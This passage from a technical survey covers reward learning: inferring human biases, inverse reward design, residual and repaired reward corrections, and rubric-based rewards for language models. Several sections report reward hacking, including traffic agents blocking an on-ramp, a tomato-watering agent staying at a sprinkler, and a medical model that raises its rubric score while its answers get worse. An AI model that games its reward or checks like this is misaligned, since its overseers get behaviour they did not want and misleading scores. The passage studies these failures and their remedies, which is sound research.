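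The theorems about behaviour apply only to this example, but something similar has happened in practice. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They expect the problem wherever a goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

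### Learning the bias from data

A designer can try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming one. Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose, so the designer still needs some prior knowledge. Shah and colleagues tested how much. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small mazes. Some planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the 12 also made random mistakes. A neural network modelled how a demonstrator turned rewards into actions. The table shows how much of the available reward a system earned by planning with the inferred reward.

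| Human model | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned jointly with the reward, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned jointly with the reward, without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning demonstrators' biases worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but only with a human-supplied prior, either a set of known rewards or the assumption that people are close to optimal. Without a prior, the network learned almost nothing about the reward but best predicted what demonstrators would do in new mazes, so a designer who chose a human model by its predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring the reward. For optimal demonstrators, the network without a prior predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64%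 for the network that started from an optimal planner.

The network was also only a rough planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choices, the system earned between 87% and 99% of the available reward with every demonstrator who made no random mistakes, including the biased ones. It beat the learned models in each of these cases, probably because biased demonstrators usually still reached the best square. With demonstrators who did make random mistakes, the system earned as little as 9%, so ignoring random mistakes did far more harm in these mazes than ignoring bias.

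In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) largely removed the loss from rough planning by training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. Their method earned nearly all the available reward in the same mazes. In a simulated robot task, it inferred that an object should be moved to a certain place from gestures that only reached towards it. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward.

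This approach still needs prior knowledge. The robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with known rewards, which a simulator can easily supply. To do the same for human values, someone would first have to know what people wanted in many similar situations. The approach also requires people to behave in deployment as they did in training.

A known bias can help a learner infer what someone prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two prizes they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals the preference. A learner that knows about the optimism can therefore learn more from the optimist than from the rational person.

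### Options that people never considered

A human model also includes an assumption about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

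Freedman and colleagues used four gridworlds to test what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they had considered, while the learner assumed a different set of routes. The error usually didn't matter, and the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. They also prove that some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the learner's. The average loss is then zero, because swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain.

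The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best route and the learner's set lacked some routes that the person did consider. The average loss was 2.06, and one case reached 24.7. In one example, the person knew of only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the learner's set was shorter and had less lava, so the learner inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys, when in fact the person disliked both.

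Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes such reversals less likely. This wouldn't help the shopper, whose robot already assumed too many options. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem because the person is shown both options, although someone who skims a long answer may still miss part of it.

### Letting people say they are undecided

Bradley–Terry treats an even split as random noise, but a person may be torn between two priorities or may not care about either option. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examined interviews with 20 people about who should receive a donated kidney and found signs of indecision in 18 of them.

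In the first simulations, which used five reward weights, undecided people had to choose. Some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and others favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned rule's average loss was at most 2.6% of the available value, but its worst-case loss was between 17% and 39%. Both losses were largest when people favoured similar candidates.

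Flanigan and Si then let people answer "undecided". With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the maximum is 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though the learner's model of their forced choices was correct, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer is informative because it confines the weights to a narrow band where the options score almost equally, while a firm choice mostly shows which option scores higher. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing.

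The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, and the learner chose its questions to be as informative as possible. Real people might say "undecided" to avoid a difficult question. A learner that treated those answers as accurate would infer that the options were nearly equal, and more such answers would make it more confident.

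## Hand-written rewards with learned corrections

Designers also make a choice when they write a reward function, so a learner can use a model of how designers choose to treat this proxy reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A simpler method uses the proxy as a prior guess and learns a correction from comparisons. Both methods use knowledge from the designer that would take many comparisons to learn, but they handle the designer's omissions very differently.

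### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Alice tests a reward function on maps of dirt and grass, where it works well. Later the robot encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't cover, and a robot that follows the reward function literally drives through it.

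Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that a robot trained on the proxy would earn in those environments, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The designer is again assumed to be noisily rational, this time in choosing among reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward function. In one approximation, the learner gives the proxy the same weight as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

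Alice's maps had no lava, so behaviour on them would have been the same for any lava weight and can't identify it. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. This robot therefore remains uncertain about the lava weight, whereas the literal robot fixes it at zero.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −5 or 5, its average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will still drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot cautious by having it sample several reward functions from the posterior and judge each step of a route by its lowest reward under any of them. In simple simulated maps, this robot reliably avoided the lava.

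It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw sensor readings for each square and no lava detector. All methods did much worse when the squares were first labelled by a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier was fairly likely to misclassify some of the lava as a target.

A robot this cautious avoids anything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out would include a giant pot of gold. One remedy, proposed in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is to ask the designer to compare further reward functions.

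The method also depends on the designer understanding the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a designer who mixes up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer rewards the wrong switch and would think any reward that made the robot press the right one was a mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward to recover. But their example only works if the designer attaches rewards to the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would produce the right behaviour despite the confusion.

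### Adding a correction to the proxy

A designer can instead keep the proxy and learn what to add to it:

reward = proxy + correction

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, derive this form from a Gaussian prior centred on the proxy. Let r₀ be the proxy, g the correction and s² the prior's variance. As with a Gaussian prior over reward weights, the MAP estimate minimises the usual loss plus a squared penalty on the distance from the prior guess, which here is the size of the correction:

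−log P(feedback | r₀ + g) + ‖g‖² / (2s²)

Where the comparisons carry no information, the correction with the smallest penalty is zero, so the reward stays at the proxy. If Alice's reward gave lava a weight of zero, lava would keep that weight until someone compared a route through lava with another route. Inverse reward design would treat the same weight as unknown.

In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit that keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at every time step. This acts as a prior that allows any correction within this range and none outside it. If the proxy reward for an action is 3 too high, no amount of feedback can lower it by more than 1. The method therefore scales down a proxy whose values vary too widely, although the proxies in their experiments were already small enough.

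### Tests on robot tasks

The algorithm builds on PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns a reward from preferences alone. In the main manipulation tasks, it works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the system stores what happens.
2. Every 5,000 steps, a labeller compares 50 pairs of stored clips, each 50 steps long.
3. The system fits the correction, a small neural network, so that the proxy plus the correction predicts the labeller's choices under Bradley–Terry.
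4. The system recalculates the reward for all stored experience and continues training the robot.

Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior. The first was a hand-written reward that penalised the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to the goal, or, for walking robots, any tilt of the torso. The second was a reward function that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote after reading the simulator's code. The researchers sampled five candidates and kept the one that ran best. The third was an imitation reward learned from demonstrations by an agent trained on the true reward.

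They tested these priors on eight simulated tasks, using a program that knew the true reward to label the comparisons. The robot received exact measurements of its surroundings in six tasks and camera images in the other two. All three priors led to faster learning than PEBBLE, and the advantage was greatest when feedback was scarce. With 5 comparisons per round instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while success rates with the hand-written and language-model priors stayed at 85% or more.

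The priors also protected against wrong labels. The table gives the success rate at pressing a button when the program reversed a random share of its answers. The researchers added each prior in turn to MRN, another preference-learning method, and the version without a prior is MRN alone.

| Prior | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
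| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Imitation | 46.5% | 28.8% |

Much of the difference is probably because wrong labels can distort the correction but can't change the proxy. The imitation prior helped least, even though its demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward. It gives little guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, whereas the distance to the button is informative wherever the gripper is. At 15%, none of the priors brought success above 49%, so even a good prior needs fairly accurate feedback.

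The priors weren't good enough on their own. On two manipulation tasks, robots trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the learned correction raised this to 100%. On the two image-based tasks, the hand-written and language-model priors couldn't use the object's current position. Robots trained on these priors alone almost never succeeded, but robots trained with the corrections solved both tasks.

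Keeping the prior separate from the correction also made training more stable. When Cao and colleagues trained a network as an imitation reward and then retrained it on preferences, the robot's success rate at pressing a button stalled at 20%, and the network barely changed after the switch to the preference objective. When they left the imitation reward unchanged and added a separate correction to it, the success rate reached 100%.

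Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons per run for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster with a hand-written prior than with PEBBLE. But the screen showed the volunteers each clip's true total reward as a guide, which an annotator would never have in practice, so the study is weak evidence about unaided human feedback.

### A backwards prior and a lazy one

Cao and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward with its sign reversed, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the button. A robot trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained on the same reward with a learned correction reached 100% success.

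The correction could undo the reversal because the network receives the proxy's value as an input and only has to learn that people prefer clips where this value is low. Suppose a state deserves −0.3 but the reversed proxy gives it 0.3. A correction of −0.6, twice the proxy's value with the opposite sign, restores the right reward. The correction must stay between −1 and 1, so it can fall by at most 2 as the proxy's value rises. That is enough to reverse the ranking of states when the proxy's values span less than 2. The reward model agreed with the true preferences almost perfectly within 50,000 steps.

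A reversed proxy is wrong about every state but still highly informative, because it measures the right distances. As with a misplaced guess about a single number, the data eventually corrected the reversed prior, but the robot learned a door-unlocking task more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior.

GPT-5 made a more realistic mistake in its reward for a walking robot. It correctly picked out forward speed, upright posture and height, but added them together, with posture and height making up half the total. A robot standing still could therefore get half the maximum reward. The task's true reward multiplies posture by a speed term, so standing still gets only a sixth of the maximum.

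The speed term gave little incentive to start walking because it was a narrow Gaussian around the target of 1 metre per second. Speeding up from rest to a quarter of the target added only about 0.01 to a reward with a maximum of 2. The correction first had to cancel the incentive to stand still. On the walking tasks, this prior led to slower learning than the hand-written one, which rewarded only an upright torso and left forward motion to be learned entirely from the data.

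*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses vision-language models, which process images as well as text, both to help design the hand-written reward and to label the comparisons that train the correction. This removes the need for human feedback, but it makes the labels a weaker check on the prior. If the models misjudge a task in the same way in both roles, the labels will repeat the mistake.

### Repairing rewards that systems exploit

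A proxy reward can do much worse than slow down learning when a capable system optimises it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe a motorway where a learned system controls some of the cars. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Systems with small neural networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the on-ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

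Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies, and with five of them the true reward fell as systems got better at earning the proxy. The harm from a fixed error in a prior therefore depends on both the size of the error and the system trained with that prior.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) present Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method designed for proxies like these. It also learns a correction to add to the proxy, but chooses different comparisons and fits the correction differently.

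In each round, the method trains a system on the current version of the reward. A labeller then compares that system's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which might be an existing system or one trained to imitate a few human demonstrations. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as it behaves differently enough to reveal what the trained system is doing wrong.

The method fits the correction g by minimising the sum of three terms:

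- the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the proxy plus the correction;
- λ₁ times the average of g(A)² + g(B)², over pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly;
- λ₂ times the average of g(preferred)², over pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly.

Here g(A) is the total correction over behaviour A. The second term discourages changes to the proxy where it agrees with people. The third discourages raising the reward of the preferred behaviour, so the method mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. Together, the two terms encode the belief that designers overrate some bad behaviour but are roughly right about the rest. This isn't strictly a prior, because the feedback determines which penalty applies to each pair. Both penalties weaken as the number of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly grows, so enough data can override the belief.

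An example adapted from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows why the direction of the correction matters. A system can choose among four options, and the reference policy always picks C.

| Option | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| C (reference) | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 12 |

The system first chooses A, but people prefer C. An ordinary fit might raise C to 7 and lower A to 6. C would then have the highest reward, so the system would copy the reference policy. Lowering A to 2 and leaving C unchanged would instead give B the highest reward, and B is a better choice than C.

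The method then stops improving. People prefer B to C, the proxy also ranks B above C, and nothing prompts the system to try D, the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, if people's choices contain no errors, the system's behaviour is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. As the example shows, it can still be well short of the best behaviour.

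### Four tests of repair

They tested the method in four simulated environments where optimising the proxy leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Result of optimising it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Worse health for the patient |
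| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler |

Simulated labellers chose according to the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. The first results averaged three runs of each method. After two rounds of feedback, reward repair clearly outperformed every alternative in three of the four environments. In the fourth, the traffic task, learning a reward from scratch did just as well, so the proxy gave no visible advantage there. By the end, reward repair matched or beat every alternative in all four environments.

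Three runs are few for methods whose results vary this much, and the researchers later added six more. Across all nine runs, reward repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in each environment except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than reward repair once feedback had begun.

Even with the savings, a single round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Each round compared every run of one policy with every run of the other, so 361 comparisons involved only 19 runs of each policy. A person would still have to judge every comparison, and some of the runs are long.

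Reward repair did well even when its assumption about designers was wrong. The insulin proxy underrates good treatment because good treatment costs money, yet reward repair still beat the alternatives. In the tomato task, it also recovered from a proxy that penalised three of the nine tomatoes, although it needed more comparisons to do so.

New systems trained on the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards did as well or better when training continued beyond the length used during repair, but those trained on the repaired insulin reward eventually got worse. The comparisons had corrected the errors that systems found within the original training time, but systems evidently found others when trained for longer.

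### Why the correction worked in one study and failed in the other

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the plain residual method of Cao and colleagues in these environments, and it performed poorly. In the tomato task, it was still failing after a large number of comparisons. On a robot arm, however, the same method had recovered from a completely reversed reward.

The difference comes mainly from which runs are compared. An agent trained on the tomato proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The plain method compares only runs by that agent, all of which collect roughly the same reward at the sprinkler. That reward nearly cancels under Bradley–Terry, so these comparisons can barely identify the proxy's error.

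The runs differ in how many tomatoes the agent waters on its way to the sprinkler. The method therefore learns to value those tomatoes, which keeps the agent in the same part of the grid. The agent never waters the tomatoes elsewhere, so no comparison can show their value. A comparison between standing at the sprinkler and watering the tomatoes elsewhere would have revealed the error.

With the reversed reward, almost any comparison reveals the error, because the proxy scores the wrong clip higher whenever the two clips show the gripper at different distances from the button. The error is also the same in every state, so the network can learn one rule from a few clips and apply it throughout.

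Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the plain method worked on robot arms because the proxies there led to behaviour that made real progress. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed proxy led to no progress and the method still corrected it. The timing of the comparisons probably helped too. Cao and colleagues asked for comparisons while the robot was still learning, and drew the clips from everything it had done so far, including its clumsy early attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an agent on each version of the reward before asking about its behaviour, so the agent had already learned to exploit the proxy.

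Better comparisons weren't enough on their own. When the researchers kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used the ordinary loss to fit the correction, performance was lower and less stable. In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. The ordinary loss raised the reward for those three, and the agent learned to copy the reference policy instead of looking for more. Using the new loss with the plain method's comparisons matched reward repair only in the traffic task.

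The correction must also be large enough to outweigh the error. If a proxy over-rewards standing at the sprinkler by 3 per step, an agent that stands there for 90 steps accumulates an error of 270. A correction limited to 1 per step can remove only 90 of that, even if every comparison exposes the error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept this limit when they tested the plain method, so it may have contributed to some of the failures, but they attribute the failure in the tomato task to the missing comparisons.

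Neither study supports starting from an arbitrary proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato proxy with a randomly initialised neural network, reward repair didn't reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning from scratch when no informative proxy exists. Cao and colleagues' robot overcame a random prior, but that prior was a random value no larger than the correction, and it probably didn't favour any behaviour consistently. A fixed random network consistently favours some behaviours over others, and exposing each of these false preferences takes a comparison.

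By contrast, a random reference policy worked about as well as those built from demonstrations or rules, so a designer with a reasonable proxy can use the method even without an existing system to compare against.

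## Written rubrics and principles in language-model reward models

Developers of language models rely on written criteria, which a judge model applies, because nobody can write a formula for a good medical answer the way a robot's designer can for the distance to a button. Cao and colleagues used comparisons to correct a hand-written reward, but developers train with most of these written criteria without any such correction.

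### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric usually has a weight. The judge marks every criterion as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Essential criteria got a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also tried showing a judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which gave the best results overall and meant they didn't have to choose weights.

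A principle is broader than a criterion. For example, a principle might be that an answer about a possibly serious symptom should use calm language and give the next steps in order. A model picks the principles that apply to a question and turns them into criteria that a judge can check.

A fixed rubric acts as a prior guess that people's choices never update. This corresponds to a data weight of 0 in the single-number threshold, where the guess beats the data only if it is within one standard error of the truth. A rubric covers many numbers, so that rule doesn't apply exactly, but it is still true that the more relevant comparisons a developer has, the more accurate a fixed rubric must be to beat them.

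A developer could let data correct a rubric's weights by treating them as the centre of a prior and then fitting the weights to preference comparisons. Any criterion the rubric leaves out would still have a weight of zero.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Whatever the reward, developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The trained model π then maximises

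average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the price of moving away. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible π gives each answer x the probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving this equation for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves −β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

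This is Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Suppose the reference model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time, and the cautious answer has a reward 2 points higher. With β = 1, the best model gives the cautious answer 45% of the time. With β = 2, it does so 23% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 86%. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero.

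The mathematics is exact, but this is a prior over what the model writes and does not directly describe what people want. The likelihood is also artificial, because nobody has observed anything with probability exp(r/β). A real likelihood gets sharper as comparisons accumulate, but here a reward model fitted to a thousand comparisons has as much influence as one fitted to a million if their scores are the same, unless the developer changes β.

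The penalty also applies to every departure from the reference model, whether it fixes a fault or exploits one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty raised a language model's proxy reward at a given distance from the reference model, but not its true reward.

### Generic criteria and criteria for one question

General criteria can be useless for choosing between two good answers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Three people with at least a master's degree judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority on the 10% of pairs held out for testing.

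| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| General criteria written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 without a rubric | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 with a rubric it wrote for the query | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B without a rubric | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B with a rubric it wrote for the query | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B after learning to write rubrics from preferences | 65.7% |

The general criteria did no better than chance, partly because of how Lv and colleagues chose the reports. They removed any with obvious errors, messy citations or thin reasoning, and kept the best two for each query. Because both reports in a pair met the general criteria, those criteria did little to distinguish them.

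During training, the rubric writer received a reward when its rubric led a judge to score the preferred report higher, and a penalty otherwise. It also received a reward for rubrics that another model rated as well made. Training with the preference reward alone gave 64.8%, and training with the other model's ratings alone gave 61.5%, so most of the improvement came from human choices.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two of their experts agreed, as a practical upper limit. The true limit is probably higher because the test labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than one expert's opinion.

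The learned rubrics were also better for training. A research system scored 41.8 on a benchmark of research reports before this training, 42.9 after training with the general criteria, 43.4 with rubrics from GPT-5, and 49.3 with the learned rubrics. Language models graded these reports, so the scores are weaker evidence than the human comparisons. The study had no expert-written rubrics for individual queries, so it doesn't show how well those would have done.

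### Criteria from a few dozen comparisons

Learning criteria can take little data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 70 comparisons, about 1.5% of a preference dataset. For each comparison, a language model proposed criteria to explain the person's choice, and a judge tried to reproduce the choice from those criteria. If the judge failed, the model revised them, up to ten times. The researchers then selected criteria that overlapped as little as possible, stopping when new ones mostly repeated earlier ones. They grouped the remaining criteria, about 60, under five headings.

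The table compares average accuracy on four reward-model benchmarks. Xie and colleagues tested two expert-written prompts, and the table gives the better result for each judge.

| Judge | No criteria | Expert-written prompt | Criteria from 70 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 82.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

The learned criteria beat the expert-written prompts by one to three points. But every judge already scored above 80% without criteria, so most of the knowledge came from the judge's own training, and the 70 comparisons mainly helped it apply that knowledge. The best conventional reward model, trained on a very large set of comparisons, still scored highest, at 90.9%. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports similar gains of 1.7 to 6.3 points for judging images, compared with the same judges without criteria.

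Criteria that nobody has checked against human choices are riskier. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had small models write their own rubrics and use them to judge pairs of answers in which the worse one was more polished. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and the researchers kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

| Rubric | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Tulu3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
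| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Rated good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Rated poor | 49.3% | 39.6% |

A poor rubric hurt almost as much as a good one helped. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, and a judge facing a new pair doesn't know which answer is preferred.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained the judge to ignore misleading rubrics. For each of about 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote 16 rubrics, and the researchers found the one that most helped it reach the human choice and the one that most misled it. They trained a rubric writer to produce the helpful kind and a judge to identify the misleading kind. When the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it decides without one, giving that prior no weight. Across four benchmarks, this raised Qwen's average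 accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5%, as good as using rubrics from a model four times larger. Tulu, a weaker model, improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, but it gained more from using the larger model's rubrics, which raised its accuracy to 70.4%.

### Where expert criteria win

In medicine, ordinary preference data can come from people whose judgments differ from physicians'. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to choose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions, all taken from public datasets. The physicians agreed with the datasets' original users only 60% to 64% of the time. They were unanimous on 55% of pairs, which implies that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to the users' choices would learn what users like, and more of the same data wouldn't teach it what physicians think.

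GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question, using the physicians' majority choice. One physician then suggested corrections and another checked the result. Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on each version of the rubrics. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and on a second medical benchmark covering reasoning and safety.

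| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Corrected by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from 119 principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

The physicians' corrections improved the HealthBench and reasoning scores but lowered the safety and ethics score. The corrections seem to have been worthwhile even though they were quick. Physicians spent a total of about five and a half minutes on each question, which had to cover three judgements and at least two reviews. The work cost about $15,000, or $2 per question.

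Lyu and colleagues also worked with physicians to condense the corrected rubrics into 119 principles. A model turned the relevant principles into criteria for each question, and these criteria did about as well on HealthBench as the corrected rubrics. Using the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions raised the HealthBench score to 52.9. The physicians' knowledge therefore carried over to questions they had never seen, as long as a model turned it into specific criteria for each one.

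Experts don't necessarily have to write the criteria themselves. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on HealthBench questions, it scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote unaided, and 35.9% when the language model could see a reference answer while writing them. Training with a judge that compared each answer directly with the reference, without a rubric, produced 31.7%, so turning the expert knowledge into criteria improved the score.

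Expert-written rubrics also did well in science. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on rubrics that experts had written for questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, and another on rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini. On new questions, the model trained on expert rubrics scored 39.2 and the other 37.1. Experts had also written the grading criteria for those questions, which probably favoured the first model. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that needs no rubric, the model trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored slightly higher, at 36.6% against 36.2%. Across all the tests, including ones on everyday questions, human-written rubrics led to higher scores on seven of nine measures.

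Physicians' criteria succeeded where the general criteria for research reports failed, probably because the physicians' criteria addressed one question at a time. The available data also differed. Lv and colleagues had thousands of choices by suitable judges, so they could learn criteria directly from those choices, whereas the public medical comparisons came mostly from non-physicians.

### Training too hard against a fixed rubric

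A rubric that works well for judging ordinary answers can fail once a model is trained to satisfy it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics for 300 steps. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

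The main cause they found was adding up the scores for separate criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one is that the answer advises taking the baby to a doctor at once. An answer scores 0.9 if it omits this advice but meets the other nine criteria, and 0.5 if it includes the advice but meets only four others. The researchers confirmed the problem by editing answers before any training. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

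Using a weighted sum means assuming that any criterion can make up for any other. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met a whole group, the final score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum. Asking the judge for one overall score gave 36.7. Both are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, and a penalty for diverging from the reference model restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The damage also depended on the field, since training on summed criteria improved creative and other writing.

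Lyu and colleagues may have avoided much of this by stopping early. They trained a similar model with the same batch size and learning rate, but usually stopped within 20 steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeat run. But Lyu and colleagues reported only overall HealthBench scores, which could rise while the model got worse at the main decision.

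The judge's mistakes add to the problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges sometimes give answers high marks for information they don't contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality in medical answers from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point scale. Quality still fell because even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

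In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked quality during training with a measure independent of the training judge and rubrics. Quality rose and then fell while the rubric score kept climbing. On one benchmark, quality ended 22 points below its peak. To keep the model from relying on one template, they randomly leave out rubric criteria during training.

Another remedy is to add criteria as new faults appear. Rezaei and colleagues started from human-written rubrics and regularly compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version. A language model listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into about eight new criteria per question. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with another model's, this raised the win rate from 46.4% with the fixed rubrics to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, the gain was much smaller,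 from 28.0% to 30.4%. A language model wrote the new criteria and no person compared the answers, so this method extends the human prior without testing it against human preferences.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, leaving some out causes an error in the direction of each training step that is at most proportional to their total weight. Their proof depends on how much the model's answers vary on the missing criteria. A missing criterion does no harm while every answer does equally well on it, which helps explain why an omission can go unnoticed until training produces answers that differ on that criterion.

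### A prior on the form of the reward

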